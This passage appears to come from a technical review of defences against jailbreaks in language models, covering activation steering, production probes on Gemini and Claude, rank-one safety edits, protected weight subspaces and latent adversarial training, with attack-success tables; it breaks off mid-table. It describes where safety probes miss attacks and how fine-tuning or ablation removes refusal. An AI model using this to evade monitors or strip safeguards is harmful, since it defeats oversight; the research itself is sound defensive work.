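The steering comes from a potential f, a small neural network that assigns one number to each activation. Training raises this number for refused activations and lowers it for harmless and simulated jailbroken ones. A penalty discourages gradients longer than 1, because the network could otherwise widen the gap between the two groups just by scaling up its output. The idea comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The largest average gap a function can achieve with gradients no longer than 1 equals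 the smallest average distance one set of activations would have to move to match the other.

When the model runs, the defence climbs the potential in 20 small steps, each of the form

x ← x + η∇f(x)

where η is the step size. The gradient ∇f(x) can point in different directions for different activations, whereas AlphaSteer can only scale one vector. Two more training terms make the gradient short at harmless activations, so that these hardly move, and long at simulated jailbroken ones.

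Training alternates between running the simulation and updating the potential f. The simulation holds f fixed and adjusts the 512 vectors to reach activations where the gradient is small and steering would have little effect. The update then holds the vectors fixed and changes f to steer those activations more strongly.

Chen and colleagues compared the result with four other defences. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) train the model further, and ROSI makes a rank-one edit to its weights. Each cell in the table gives the mean StrongREJECT score over the six attack families, then the refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench questions that resemble harmful ones, both as percentages.

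| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 7.4 | 59.7 / 1.7 | 33.3 / 4.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 / 49.0 | 5.4 / 83.3 | 5.7 / 35.5 |
| LAT | 5.1 / 38.4 | 6.7 / 32.3 | 5.8 / 28.3 |
| ROSI | 6.0 / 31.4 | 8.5 / 35.7 | 7.8 / 31.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4 / 24.4 | 5.9 / 25.6 | 4.5 / 25.5 |
| Learned potential | 4.0 / 16.6 | 5.3 / 20.7 | 4.5 / 23.3 |

The learned potential matched AlphaSteer on attacks, even though AlphaSteer had been fitted to all six attack families, at least on Mistral. On the five families other than GCG, the learned potential scored 4.9% on Mistral, compared with 32.3% for AlphaSteer fitted only to GCG. Most differences between the defences on attacks are one or two percentage points, too small to rank them without repeated runs.

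The defences differ much more in over-refusal. All three models refused the fewest harmless questions with the learned potential, but Mistral still refused about 12 times as many with it as with no defence. The comparison probably favours the learned potential, since 500 of its training prompts also came from OR-Bench. AlphaSteer's refusal rates of 24% to 26% show that generalisation can fail for harmless prompts too. Its constraint protects activations like those used to build the null space, and a borderline question may produce activations unlike them.

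Most of the improvement on unseen attacks may come from the simulated training data rather than from the more flexible steering. Chen and colleagues tested a linear, one-step version on Mistral, and it scored a mean of 5.9% over five families, against 4.9% for the full method. If they trained both versions on the same simulated activations, as a fair test of flexibility would require, a linear map did nearly as well as the full method given varied enough training data.

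Ordinary GCG prompts scored 7.1% against the defended Mistral model. Optimising the suffixes with the defence running raised the score to 12.6%, and also searching for activations with small gradients raised it to 15.5%. The undefended model scored 63.3%, so the defence kept most of its effect under these direct attacks.

An attacker might do better than these figures show. The search looks for suffixes that make a chosen harmful answer likely, and a lower loss means the answer is more likely. The ordinary adaptive search ended with a loss of 0.96, while the one that also targeted the gradient ended at 0.82, so the ordinary search had missed suffixes that were better even by its own criterion. Chen and colleagues ran adaptive tests only with GCG and on one model.

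### Measuring how well the simulation covers real attacks

To explain why simulation helps, Chen and colleagues measured how closely the simulated activations approach real ones. For each attack family, they computed the ten main principal components of its activations. With these as the columns of a matrix B, the coverage of a simulated activation x is

coverage(x) = ‖BBᵀx‖² / ‖x‖²

This is the share of x's squared length inside the family's ten-dimensional subspace. They then averaged the 20 simulated activations with the highest coverage.

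Coverage rose during training while attack scores fell, but this is weak evidence because almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the scores. Comparisons between training methods are more informative. When Chen and colleagues removed the adversarial part of the search, coverage stayed low and robustness improved less. When they searched only for activations that made the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement, coverage grew for a few families and then levelled off, and the final scores were worse.

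The coverage measure has several weaknesses. It uses only the best 20 points, so coverage would be 100% even if just 20 of 10,000 simulated activations lay inside the subspace and all the others lay far from it. Those 20 points also don't have to be spread out, so coverage would still be 100% if they all lay along one principal component and left the other nine dimensions empty. Because the formula squares lengths, a point on the opposite side of the origin from every real jailbreak scores as well as one among them.

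The formula also uses raw activations without subtracting their mean. Principal components normally describe variation around a mean, and the mean can be much larger than the variation. Suppose the real attacks' mean has length 10 and is perpendicular to the subspace. A simulated activation that differs from this mean by a vector of length 3 lying entirely in the subspace would have a coverage of only 9/109, or about 8%. If the mean lay inside the subspace instead, almost any activation near the mean would score highly.

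Chen and colleagues describe coverage as a proxy rather than causal proof. They also expect their linear additions to be poor at reaching the activations that ciphers and encoded text produce, and none of their six test families uses such text.

### The claim for a shared safety subspace

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeSteer* that one small subspace can protect against many attacks. They studied models that take both images and text. Attackers can target these models with altered pictures or harmful text drawn in an image.

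SafeSteer first measures how the activation changes when a safety instruction precedes the prompt. Zeng and colleagues collected these changes for many harmful and harmless inputs and used singular value decomposition to find the five directions that account for most of them. They call the span of these directions the safety subspace. For a new input, the method computes the change v again, amplifies the part inside the subspace and weakens the rest:

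v′ = a·BBᵀv + b·(I − BBᵀ)v, with a > 1 and 0 ≤ b < 1

The columns of B are the five directions. Unless b is zero, the steering vector is not confined to the subspace.

A nonlinear classifier reads activations from several layers and estimates the probability p that the input is harmful. Steering strength is proportional to 2p − 1, so the activations of inputs that look harmless move away from refusal. At full strength in LLaVA-v1.5, the added vector is as long as the activation, and the model also receives the safety instruction.

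Zeng and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests, each in plain form and under seven attacks. With the defence, average attack success fell from 62.8% to 5.9% in LLaVA-v1.5, from 25.6% to 1.8% in MiniGPT-4 and from 24.4% to 3.7% in Qwen2.5-VL. Success rates also varied less between attacks, which they take as evidence that the method generalises. But rates that are nearly all close to zero can't vary much, whichever part of the defence lowered them.

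In another experiment, they added the parts one at a time to LLaVA-v1.5 and counted successful attacks out of 320.

| Parts in use | Successful attacks | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 28.1 |
| Safety instruction on every input | 68 | 9.2 |
| Safety instruction only when the classifier detects harm | 68 | 27.8 |
| With unrefined steering | 43 | 28.0 |
| With the safety subspace | 35 | 29.7 |
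| With strength set by the classifier | 19 | 29.8 |

Of the 182 attacks that the complete system stopped, the safety instruction accounts for 133 and the subspace for 8. A difference of 8 out of 320 is about one standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The order in which the components were added could affect these shares, but the experiment gives little evidence that the subspace is what generalises.

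The classifier separated harmful from harmless inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, where 1 means perfect ranking. All the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary image questions, so the classifier may have relied partly on differences between datasets. Zeng and colleagues chose a five-dimensional subspace because it gave the best results on LLaVA-v1.5. They did not refit it with one attack family left out, a check that Chen and colleagues ran on AlphaSteer.

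Averages over attacks can be misleading. SCANS, a conditional steering method tested as a baseline, kept attack success on Qwen2.5-VL to 5% or less for seven of the eight input types, but all 40 attacks of the remaining type, UMK, succeeded. The average success rate of 13.1% makes the defence look fairly good, although an attacker can choose to use only UMK.

### Linear probes as production filters

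Google and Anthropic both published papers on probes for live systems in January 2026. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mostly on short prompts and tested on longer ones, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks missing from the training data.

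The simplest probe computes a linear score for each token and averages the scores over the prompt. A second version keeps the linear scoring but replaces the overall average with a running one:

m(j) = 0.5·s(j) + 0.5·m(j − 1)

where s(j) is the score for token j. The highest value of m anywhere in the prompt decides the result. The table compares both with the more complex probe that the researchers selected, which weights tokens by learned attention, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself acting as a classifier.

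| | Linear, overall average | Linear, running average | Attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long contexts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
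| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary long contexts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

With overall averaging, the linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long context because the average diluted the signal. A running average of the same kind of linear score missed only 1.7%, so the failure doesn't show that the probe's direction is wrong for such inputs. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 5 each among 900,000 that score −1, the overall average is still about −1, while the running average climbs from −1 to 4.6 within four harmful tokens.

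The same sensitivity causes false alarms, because a few high scores in a row are enough to trigger the detector, and this can happen at many points in a prompt of nearly a million tokens. The running average flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The two linear probes therefore make opposite errors, and we cannot tell from the table how many errors of each kind a better threshold would prevent.

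Attention probes detected known jailbreaks well without being trained on them, but a standard attention probe missed 87.9% of long-context attacks. Training it on long prompts cut this to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe, trained on short prompts, missed 3.0% by computing attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and using the highest one.

That probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini wrote each story in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe, so the result measures performance on an unseen attack, although the researchers call the set "adaptive". An attacker who could test prompts against the probe might do better, and the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The work has nevertheless informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini.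 The researchers recommend pairing a probe with a language model that judges the uncertain cases. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone.

Small changes that are not attacks can also disturb a probe. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that an ordinary typo sharply rotates the activation at the affected token, but that the effect fades quickly over later tokens. A probe that reads a single position can therefore give a different result when a typo falls there, even though the request means the same thing and the model usually still understands it.

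Anthropic's results are better, on an easier test. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads all layers together, which amounts to one direction per layer:

score = w₁ᵀx₁ + w₂ᵀx₂ + … + b

where x₁, x₂ and so on are one token's activations at successive layers. To lower the score, an attack has to reduce the weighted sum across the whole network. During training, the researchers averaged scores over windows of 16 tokens and gave most weight to the windows that looked most harmful.

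A probe that reads all of a model's layers was tested on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts from people whose attempts had not been used to train the classifiers. With the probe's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe did almost as well as a classifier built from a separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

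Holding out people is a weaker test than holding out attack families, because different people may use the same techniques. Cunningham and colleagues also cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, which excluded the very long contexts on which Google's simplest probe failed, and the attackers had not developed their attacks against this probe. However, the probe reads the model's answer as well as the prompt, while Google's probes read only prompts. This may help detection generalise, because a useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form, no matter how the attacker disguises the request.

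In the production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe can use a low threshold because it passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage instead of blocking them. In December 2025, it passed on about 5.5% of traffic. A low threshold catches unfamiliar attacks that score somewhat lower than the attacks seen in training, but an attack that scores as low as ordinary conversation still never reaches the second stage.

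Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on this system and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had 0.0088 such vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. At that rate, 198,000 independent attempts would find one or none almost half the time. The human tests are therefore consistent with the probe either improving robustness or only preserving it. In either case, the system uses about an eighth as much computation as the earlier one.

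## Can a low-rank change to the weights make a model robustly safe?

A rank-one edit to the weights can cut the success rate of many known jailbreaks by half or more, so a low-rank defence can work on prompts it was not fitted to. However, the protection varies greatly between models, and it does not stop people who can fine-tune the model, because blocking a few directions in the weights leaves them many other ways to remove refusal.

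### What a low-rank update changes

A weight matrix W turns a layer's internal vector z into the output Wz, which the layer adds to the residual stream. A low-rank update replaces W with W + BA, so the layer now writes

Wz + B(Az)

In a three-dimensional example, B is the column (0, 0, 1) and A is the row (1, 2, 0). Their product BA is a 3 × 3 matrix whose first two rows are zeros and whose last row is (1, 2, 0). For the input z = (3, 1, 5), Az is 5, so the edit adds (0, 0, 5) to the layer's output. The edit depends on z only through the single number Az, and it always adds a multiple of B. If an attack changes z by (2, −1, 4), Az is still 5 and the edit adds the same vector. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but 8,192 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one update to it.

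The rank limits what the edit writes at its own layer, but later layers can turn that one direction into several. Suppose the next layer computes two numbers from the first and third coordinates of the activation, h₁ and h₃:

max(0, h₃ + h₁) and max(0, h₃ − h₁)

If the edit raises h₃ from 0 to 2, the two numbers change from (4, 0) to (6, 0) for an input with h₁ = 4, and from (0, 4) to (0, 6) for an input with h₁ = −4. The edit writes to one direction, but its effects at the next layer span two dimensions. A rank-one edit can therefore produce different replies to different requests. Like a fixed steering vector, it can also protect against perturbations in directions it never writes to.

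### Rank-one safety injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, reversed the rank-one edit that removes refusal. Their method, rank-one safety injection (ROSI), needs no training. It computes a difference-in-means direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α·u·w̄ᵀ

Here u is the direction scaled to length one, α sets the strength, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W.

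ROSI is meant to give an average input a small push towards refusal. The size of the push varies with the input because it depends on w̄ᵀz, the average of all the numbers in Wz. The formula does not ensure that this average is larger for harmful requests, or even that it is positive. When it is negative, the change to W pushes the activation away from refusal. ROSI is therefore more like steering on every input than steering that a detector switches on.

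Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine chat models on four sets of prompts: DAN, a collection of role-play templates; HarmBench; WildGuardTest, which mixes plain and adversarial requests; and WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests disguised with tactics seen in real use. They used the WildGuard classifier to judge the answers. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on each set except WildGuardTest, and the percentage of 512 harmless Alpaca requests that the model answered, before and after the edit.

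| Model | DAN | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 → 0.0 | 5.9 → 5.3 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 99.6 → 99.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.3 → 1.0 | 6.2 → 3.4 | 42.3 → 8.2 | 99.4 → 99.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 36.0 → 7.0 | 31.6 → 12.8 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 98.6 → 91.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.3 → 11.7 | 22.5 → 1.9 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 100.0 → 99.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32.3 → 5.0 | 7.2 → 1.6 | 81.2 → 43.9 | 100.0 → 99.4 |
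| Yi 6B | 52.0 → 15.3 | 20.9 → 7.8 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 99.6 → 97.7 |

If the 50 harmful requests were plainly worded, like the examples in the paper, every jailbreak in these tests was an unseen attack, and one direction fitted without jailbreaks blocked many of them. But more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked on the Qwen and Yi models. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the results do not show how the edited models would fare against adaptive attacks.

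The edit changed most standard benchmark scores by less than one point, although accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 4.4 points in the smallest Qwen model. TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine models, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction lowered them.

Alpaca requests are an easy test of over-refusal because few of them resemble harmful ones. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, models with ROSI refused about a third of harmless OR-Bench questions, far more than the same models did without it. Some of ROSI's robustness therefore seems to come from a general shift towards refusing.

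Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied ROSI to four Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety. They computed the direction while each model had a system prompt to refuse harmful requests, then removed the prompt. ROSI raised the 8B Llama version's refusal rate on 550 plain harmful requests from 65.8% to 100%, but reduced attack success under DAN templates only from 90.3% to 82.3%. A rank-one edit can therefore restore refusal of plain requests and still leave a model almost as easy to jailbreak.

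The edit's effect depended heavily on how the researchers computed the direction. When they computed it without the system prompt, three of the four Dolphin models refused fewer harmful requests after the edit than before. The refusal rate of the 24B Mistral version, for example, fell from 64.4% to 47.8% with this direction but rose from 64.4% to 92.0% with the direction computed with the prompt.

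### Choosing the subspace of a trained update

ROSI fixes its direction in advance, while ordinary LoRA training learns useful directions from random starting values. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a method called SAILS. Wang and colleagues ran sparse autoencoders on safe and unsafe answers and picked the features whose average activity differed most between the two. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds an activation. They took the main principal components of the selected directions as a safety subspace and used them as the starting columns of B. They then trained B and A on about 11,500 examples from red-teaming conversations plus some ordinary instructions.

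The table compares SAILS with LoRA at the same rank of 16, with fine-tuning of all the weights, and with the developers' instruction-tuned models. Each cell gives the share of safe answers on held-out red-teaming prompts, then the success rate of GCG suffixes, both as percentages.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 / 32.6 | 57.6 / 34.0 | 62.0 / 31.1 |
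| All weights | 89.2 / 21.6 | 92.2 / 19.7 | 92.8 / 19.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 87.6 / 24.7 | 92.4 / 20.3 | 92.0 / 20.9 |
| SAILS | 96.8 / 15.7 | 99.6 / 13.1 | 99.2 / 14.0 |
| Developer's training | 94.6 / 15.1 | 98.2 / 13.0 | 97.8 / 14.7 |

The starting point of training seems to have mattered more than the rank of the weight change. Fine-tuning all the weights, with no limit on rank, protected only slightly better against GCG than LoRA did, while SAILS protected better than both with the same rank as LoRA. However, the capability benchmarks consist of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so they would not show whether SAILS made the models refuse more harmless requests.

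Wang and colleagues support their approach with a theorem about recovering a safety subspace of dimension r. They measure the error as the size of the difference between the true projector and the estimated one:

‖P(estimated) − P(true)‖ = √(r − 1)

when the estimate is a single difference-in-means vector. The error is 0 for r = 1 and 2 for r = 5, however much data the researcher collects, because one vector cannot span five dimensions. Selecting autoencoder features can make the error as small as desired, if each relevant concept has its own feature and the decoder directions are accurate. The theorem also assumes that features unrelated to safety have exactly the same average on safe and unsafe answers. Real datasets rarely satisfy this, since safe and unsafe answers also differ in length, tone and subject.

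The experiments do not show that safety is confined to the recovered subspace. On Gemma 2 2B, starting in the subspace gave 96.8% safe answers, and adding a penalty that kept activations inside it during training lowered this to 95.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that the subspace shifts during training, so the final update may also write along directions they had not interpreted.

### Is there a distinct safety subspace in the weights?

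*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) sets two criteria for a safety subspace in the weights. First, updates that improve or damage safety should lie mostly inside the subspace. Second, updates for unrelated tasks should barely overlap with it, and projecting them onto it should leave safety unchanged. If both criteria were met, a developer could fine-tune a model on new material and filter out the part of the update that harmed safety.

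The researchers tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the difference. They repeated this with models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers, because a developer's alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions. With P as the projector onto the top k directions, they split a later fine-tuning update Δ into

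PΔ and (I − P)Δ

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only PΔ, the part of the update inside the subspace. PΔ made up about the same share of the update's squared length for both kinds of data, and random subspaces captured about as much. But PΔ affected behaviour more than an equally large part of the update in random directions. It improved mathematics after training on mathematics and raised harmfulness after training on harmful answers.

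When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, the complete update raised mathematics accuracy from 47% to 60% and average harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the top half of the directions preserved about 62% of the accuracy gain and 41% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with about 38% and 21% for a random half.

Ponkshe and colleagues then tried to make the mixed update less harmful by removing PΔ, but accuracy fell along with harmfulness. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. They conclude that the top directions are the ones along which any kind of learning changes the model most, and are not specific to safety.

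A different set of directions might still meet the criteria, so they also compared the main subspaces of the updates directly. For two subspaces with orthonormal bases Q₁ and Q₂ and dimensions k₁ and k₂,

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average, and all pairs of updates overlapped more than this. The largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates in the aligned models, and between the mathematics and safety updates in the models fine-tuned on safe answers. If there were a shared safety subspace, one would expect the largest overlap to be between alignment and harmful fine-tuning, since they change safety in opposite directions.

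This is good evidence against filtering a finished update through its largest directions, but weaker evidence against the existence of a small safety subspace, which could lie among many directions that all training uses.

The researchers found similar overlaps between activations on mathematics prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts, and concluded that safety is not linearly separable. But two groups of activations can span the same subspace and still be linearly separable. Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations (5, −1) and (−5, −1), and harmful ones produce (5, 1) and (−5, 1). Both groups span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates them. A refusal direction can therefore exist even if activations on harmful and harmless prompts span the same subspace.

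### Protecting a subspace during fine-tuning

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, report that the safety-relevant directions in the weights are few and worth protecting. They look for the directions in which small weight changes most affect the model's answers to 500 safety examples, a mixture of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. For each LoRA layer, they compute

F = average of ggᵀ

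where g is the gradient of an example answer's log-probability with respect to the layer's LoRA weights. This is the empirical Fisher information matrix, and its largest eigenvalues belong to the most sensitive directions. On average, about 8 eigenvectors accounted for 90% of the total, in layers with as many as 131,072 LoRA weights. With a random sample of training data, the eigenvalues were nearly equal.

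The sharp decay could be partly because the examples are similar. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so their gradients may point in similar directions regardless of how safety is structured in the model. A sample of equally repetitive answers on a harmless subject would be a better control than a random sample.

The results of protecting the subspace are stronger evidence that it matters. While training on a new subject, SafeAnchor removes the part of each gradient that lies in the subspace:

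g′ = (I − VVᵀ)g

where the columns of V are the selected eigenvectors. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on medicine, law and code in turn, and scored its safety on a scale to 100 that combines refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias. Ordinary LoRA lowered the score from 91.4 to 43.6. With strict projection it ended at 79.6. A looser projection, a penalty on changed answers to the safety examples, and brief retraining when refusal rates fell brought it to 85.2.

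Strict projection also reduced what the model learned. The average score on the three subjects was 38.2 before training, 62.5 after training without projection and 58.3 with it, so about a sixth of the improvement depended on directions that the method protected. As Ponkshe and colleagues would predict, the subspace is therefore not exclusive to safety, but most of the learning could take place outside it.

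The timing of the projection may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Ponkshe and colleagues removed part of an update after training, by which time the rest of the update may have depended on that part. SafeAnchor blocks the directions during training, so the model can still learn the task another way. The two methods also select different directions, because the directions in which alignment changed the weights most are not necessarily the ones to which refusals are most sensitive.

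After the three rounds of training, Guo and colleagues attacked the models with GCG suffixes. SafeAnchor's model refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 54.6% for the best alternative and 31.2% for ordinary LoRA. They limited the suffix search to 20 steps instead of the usual 500, so a full search would probably succeed more often. They also don't report the original model's refusal rate under this attack, so we can't tell how much of its robustness SafeAnchor preserved.

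### Harmful updates outside a blocked subspace

Guo and colleagues trained on ordinary subject matter, which, unlike harmful fine-tuning, does not push the optimiser to find a way around the protected directions. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to SafeAnchor, studies a setting where a company fine-tunes its model on data from customers, and an attacker includes harmful examples in that data.

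Lu and colleagues argue that blocking particular directions cannot prevent this, because harmful updates exist almost everywhere in the space of weights. They consider rank-one updates of the form

ΔW = baᵀ

where a is a random vector that stays fixed and b is learned from harmful data. Their first proposition is that two such updates with independently drawn vectors a₁ and a₂ are almost orthogonal, whatever b₁ and b₂ turn out to be. The proof multiplies two cosines:

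cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(b₁, b₂) · cos(a₁, a₂)

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/64, so the product is at most about that size. The proposition assumes that the entries of a₁ and a₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the dimension is large. It gives only approximate orthogonality.

The second proposition is that a randomly chosen update of this kind can almost surely reduce the loss on harmful data. If G is the gradient of that loss with respect to W, the gradient with respect to b is Ga when b starts at zero. Unless G is zero, Ga is nonzero with probability one for a random a, so some small change to b lowers the loss. The loss may not fall far enough for the model to give harmful answers, so the claim that such updates remain effective depends on experiments. In each of eight trials with different random vectors, more than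 65% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful, and the cosines between the updates were below 0.01.

The same geometry applies to a fixed set of blocked directions. On average, a random direction in the space of 131,072 weights has only 0.006% of its squared length inside an eight-dimensional subspace, so SafeAnchor's projection would hardly change an update in that direction. SafeAnchor's monitoring might still detect falling refusal rates.

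Orthogonal weight updates can change activations along the same direction. The update baᵀ adds b(aᵀz) to the layer's output, where z is the layer's input. Two updates with the same b are orthogonal if their vectors a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, but both change the output along b. All eight harmful updates could therefore have suppressed a single refusal direction, so their number is not evidence that the model has eight separate refusal mechanisms.

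Lu and colleagues' own defence relies on this difference between weights and activations. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes to the model's final-layer activations on a few harmful requests, but does not otherwise constrain the weights. With eight such requests, it lowered the average share of harmful answers across four tasks from 70.7% to 5.7%. With the penalty at an intermediate layer instead, more than half of the answers were still harmful, probably because later layers learned to undo the constraint. The defence works only while the company controls the training, because someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them without the penalty.

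The two propositions concern changes to weights and do not settle how robust a model is to prompts. An attacker who fine-tunes a model can choose b freely for a given a, while a prompt leaves the matrices unchanged and can change only the vectors z that pass through them. There may be many harmful weight updates even if few prompts produce the corresponding changes in activations. Lu and colleagues note that their defence does not directly stop jailbreak prompts. Conversely, ROSI has succeeded against prompts but gives no protection from someone who has the weights and can subtract its rank-one update.

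## Does training against internal perturbations protect beyond the directions perturbed?

Training against internal perturbations often protects beyond the directions perturbed. Models trained to refuse with one direction removed from their activations also resist optimised suffixes, automated rewriting and code attacks that were not used in training. The extent of this protection varies between models, and training against perturbations in every direction has not clearly widened it. In some models trained this way, ablating the refusal direction still disables refusal almost as easily as before.

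### Coverage in directions and in distance

Latent adversarial training (LAT) and continuous adversarial training (CAT) both date from 2024. LAT searches for the most damaging perturbation δ of an activation H, up to a length ε. In the targeted version, the search maximises

log p(harmful answer | H + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The developer then updates the weights so that the model refuses with that δ in place, and searches again against the updated model. CAT applies the same idea to the embeddings, before the first layer. Both methods can perturb the model in any direction.

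In the linear model of the safety margin, the worst perturbation of length ε lowers the margin by ε‖g‖. If the search finds this perturbation and the language model still refuses, it also refuses under every other perturbation of that length at that layer. ReFAT covers only perturbations along the refusal direction, but it covers them at any length.

Suppose a harmful request has a refusal component of 10, and LAT uses perturbations of length up to ε = 3. A model with a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 1 along the refusal direction passes LAT's test, because 4 − 3 is positive. But ablation removes the full component of 10, so the model complies. Another model might have a margin of 2 that depends entirely on a different direction, so it refuses under ablation but fails against a perturbation of length 3 along that direction. Training against one of these attacks therefore doesn't guarantee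 protection against the other.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu and colleagues based ReFAT on a reset experiment. They took GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written template prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, and reset the refusal component to its average on the plain requests. Success rates fell sharply for all four families, and text quality did not suffer. In these models, the changes that the prompts made outside the refusal direction were therefore seldom enough by themselves for an attack to succeed. This conclusion would be weaker if the same reset also made the models refuse harmless requests, because a strong refusal component can override almost anything, as fixed steering does.

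They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. For each harmful request, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, and directions from the last few layers ranked among the most damaging. This is a weak test, because in 4,096 dimensions a vector whose cosine with the worst direction is only 0.05 would do more damage than any of the 99 random vectors about 93% of the time, yet it would do only a twentieth of the worst possible damage.

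Every four training steps, Yu and colleagues draw 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and use them to compute a new difference-in-means vector at each layer. They remove this vector from the activations on harmful requests with a set probability, and train the model to refuse either way. For harmless requests, they leave the activations unchanged and train the model to answer helpfully. The data consist of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless XSTest questions. After training, the model runs without ablation.

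The table shows their results for Llama-3 8B as the percentage of 400 harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over three judges. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes through the model per training update.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Refusal direction ablated | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | none |
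| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 1 / 1 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 1.5 / 1 |

Ablation is the only one of these attacks that matches ReFAT's training perturbation, so the drops in attack success under GCG and PAIR are protection against unseen attacks. Refusal training on the same data did not produce these drops. ReFAT used about a tenth of the compute of LAT or CAT, and far less than R2D2, which runs GCG during training. The model still answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest questions.

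GCG and PAIR search for prompts that work on a particular target, and HarmBench's standard versions run that search against the model under test. However, nobody designed an attack specifically for ReFAT. The GCG prompts that still worked often pushed the model into Italian or slang, far from the plain English instructions used to compute the direction. Yu and colleagues suggest computing it from more varied language.

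### Masking and calibration

A second group got weaker results from ReFAT on most models. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ReFAT with its own method, LATPC, on HarmBench. Each cell shows attack success with no defence, with ReFAT and with LATPC.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2 7B |
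|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.8 / 0.0 / 0.6 | 52.8 / 13.8 / 0.6 | 6.3 / 0.0 / 1.9 | 24.5 / 21.4 / 13.8 |
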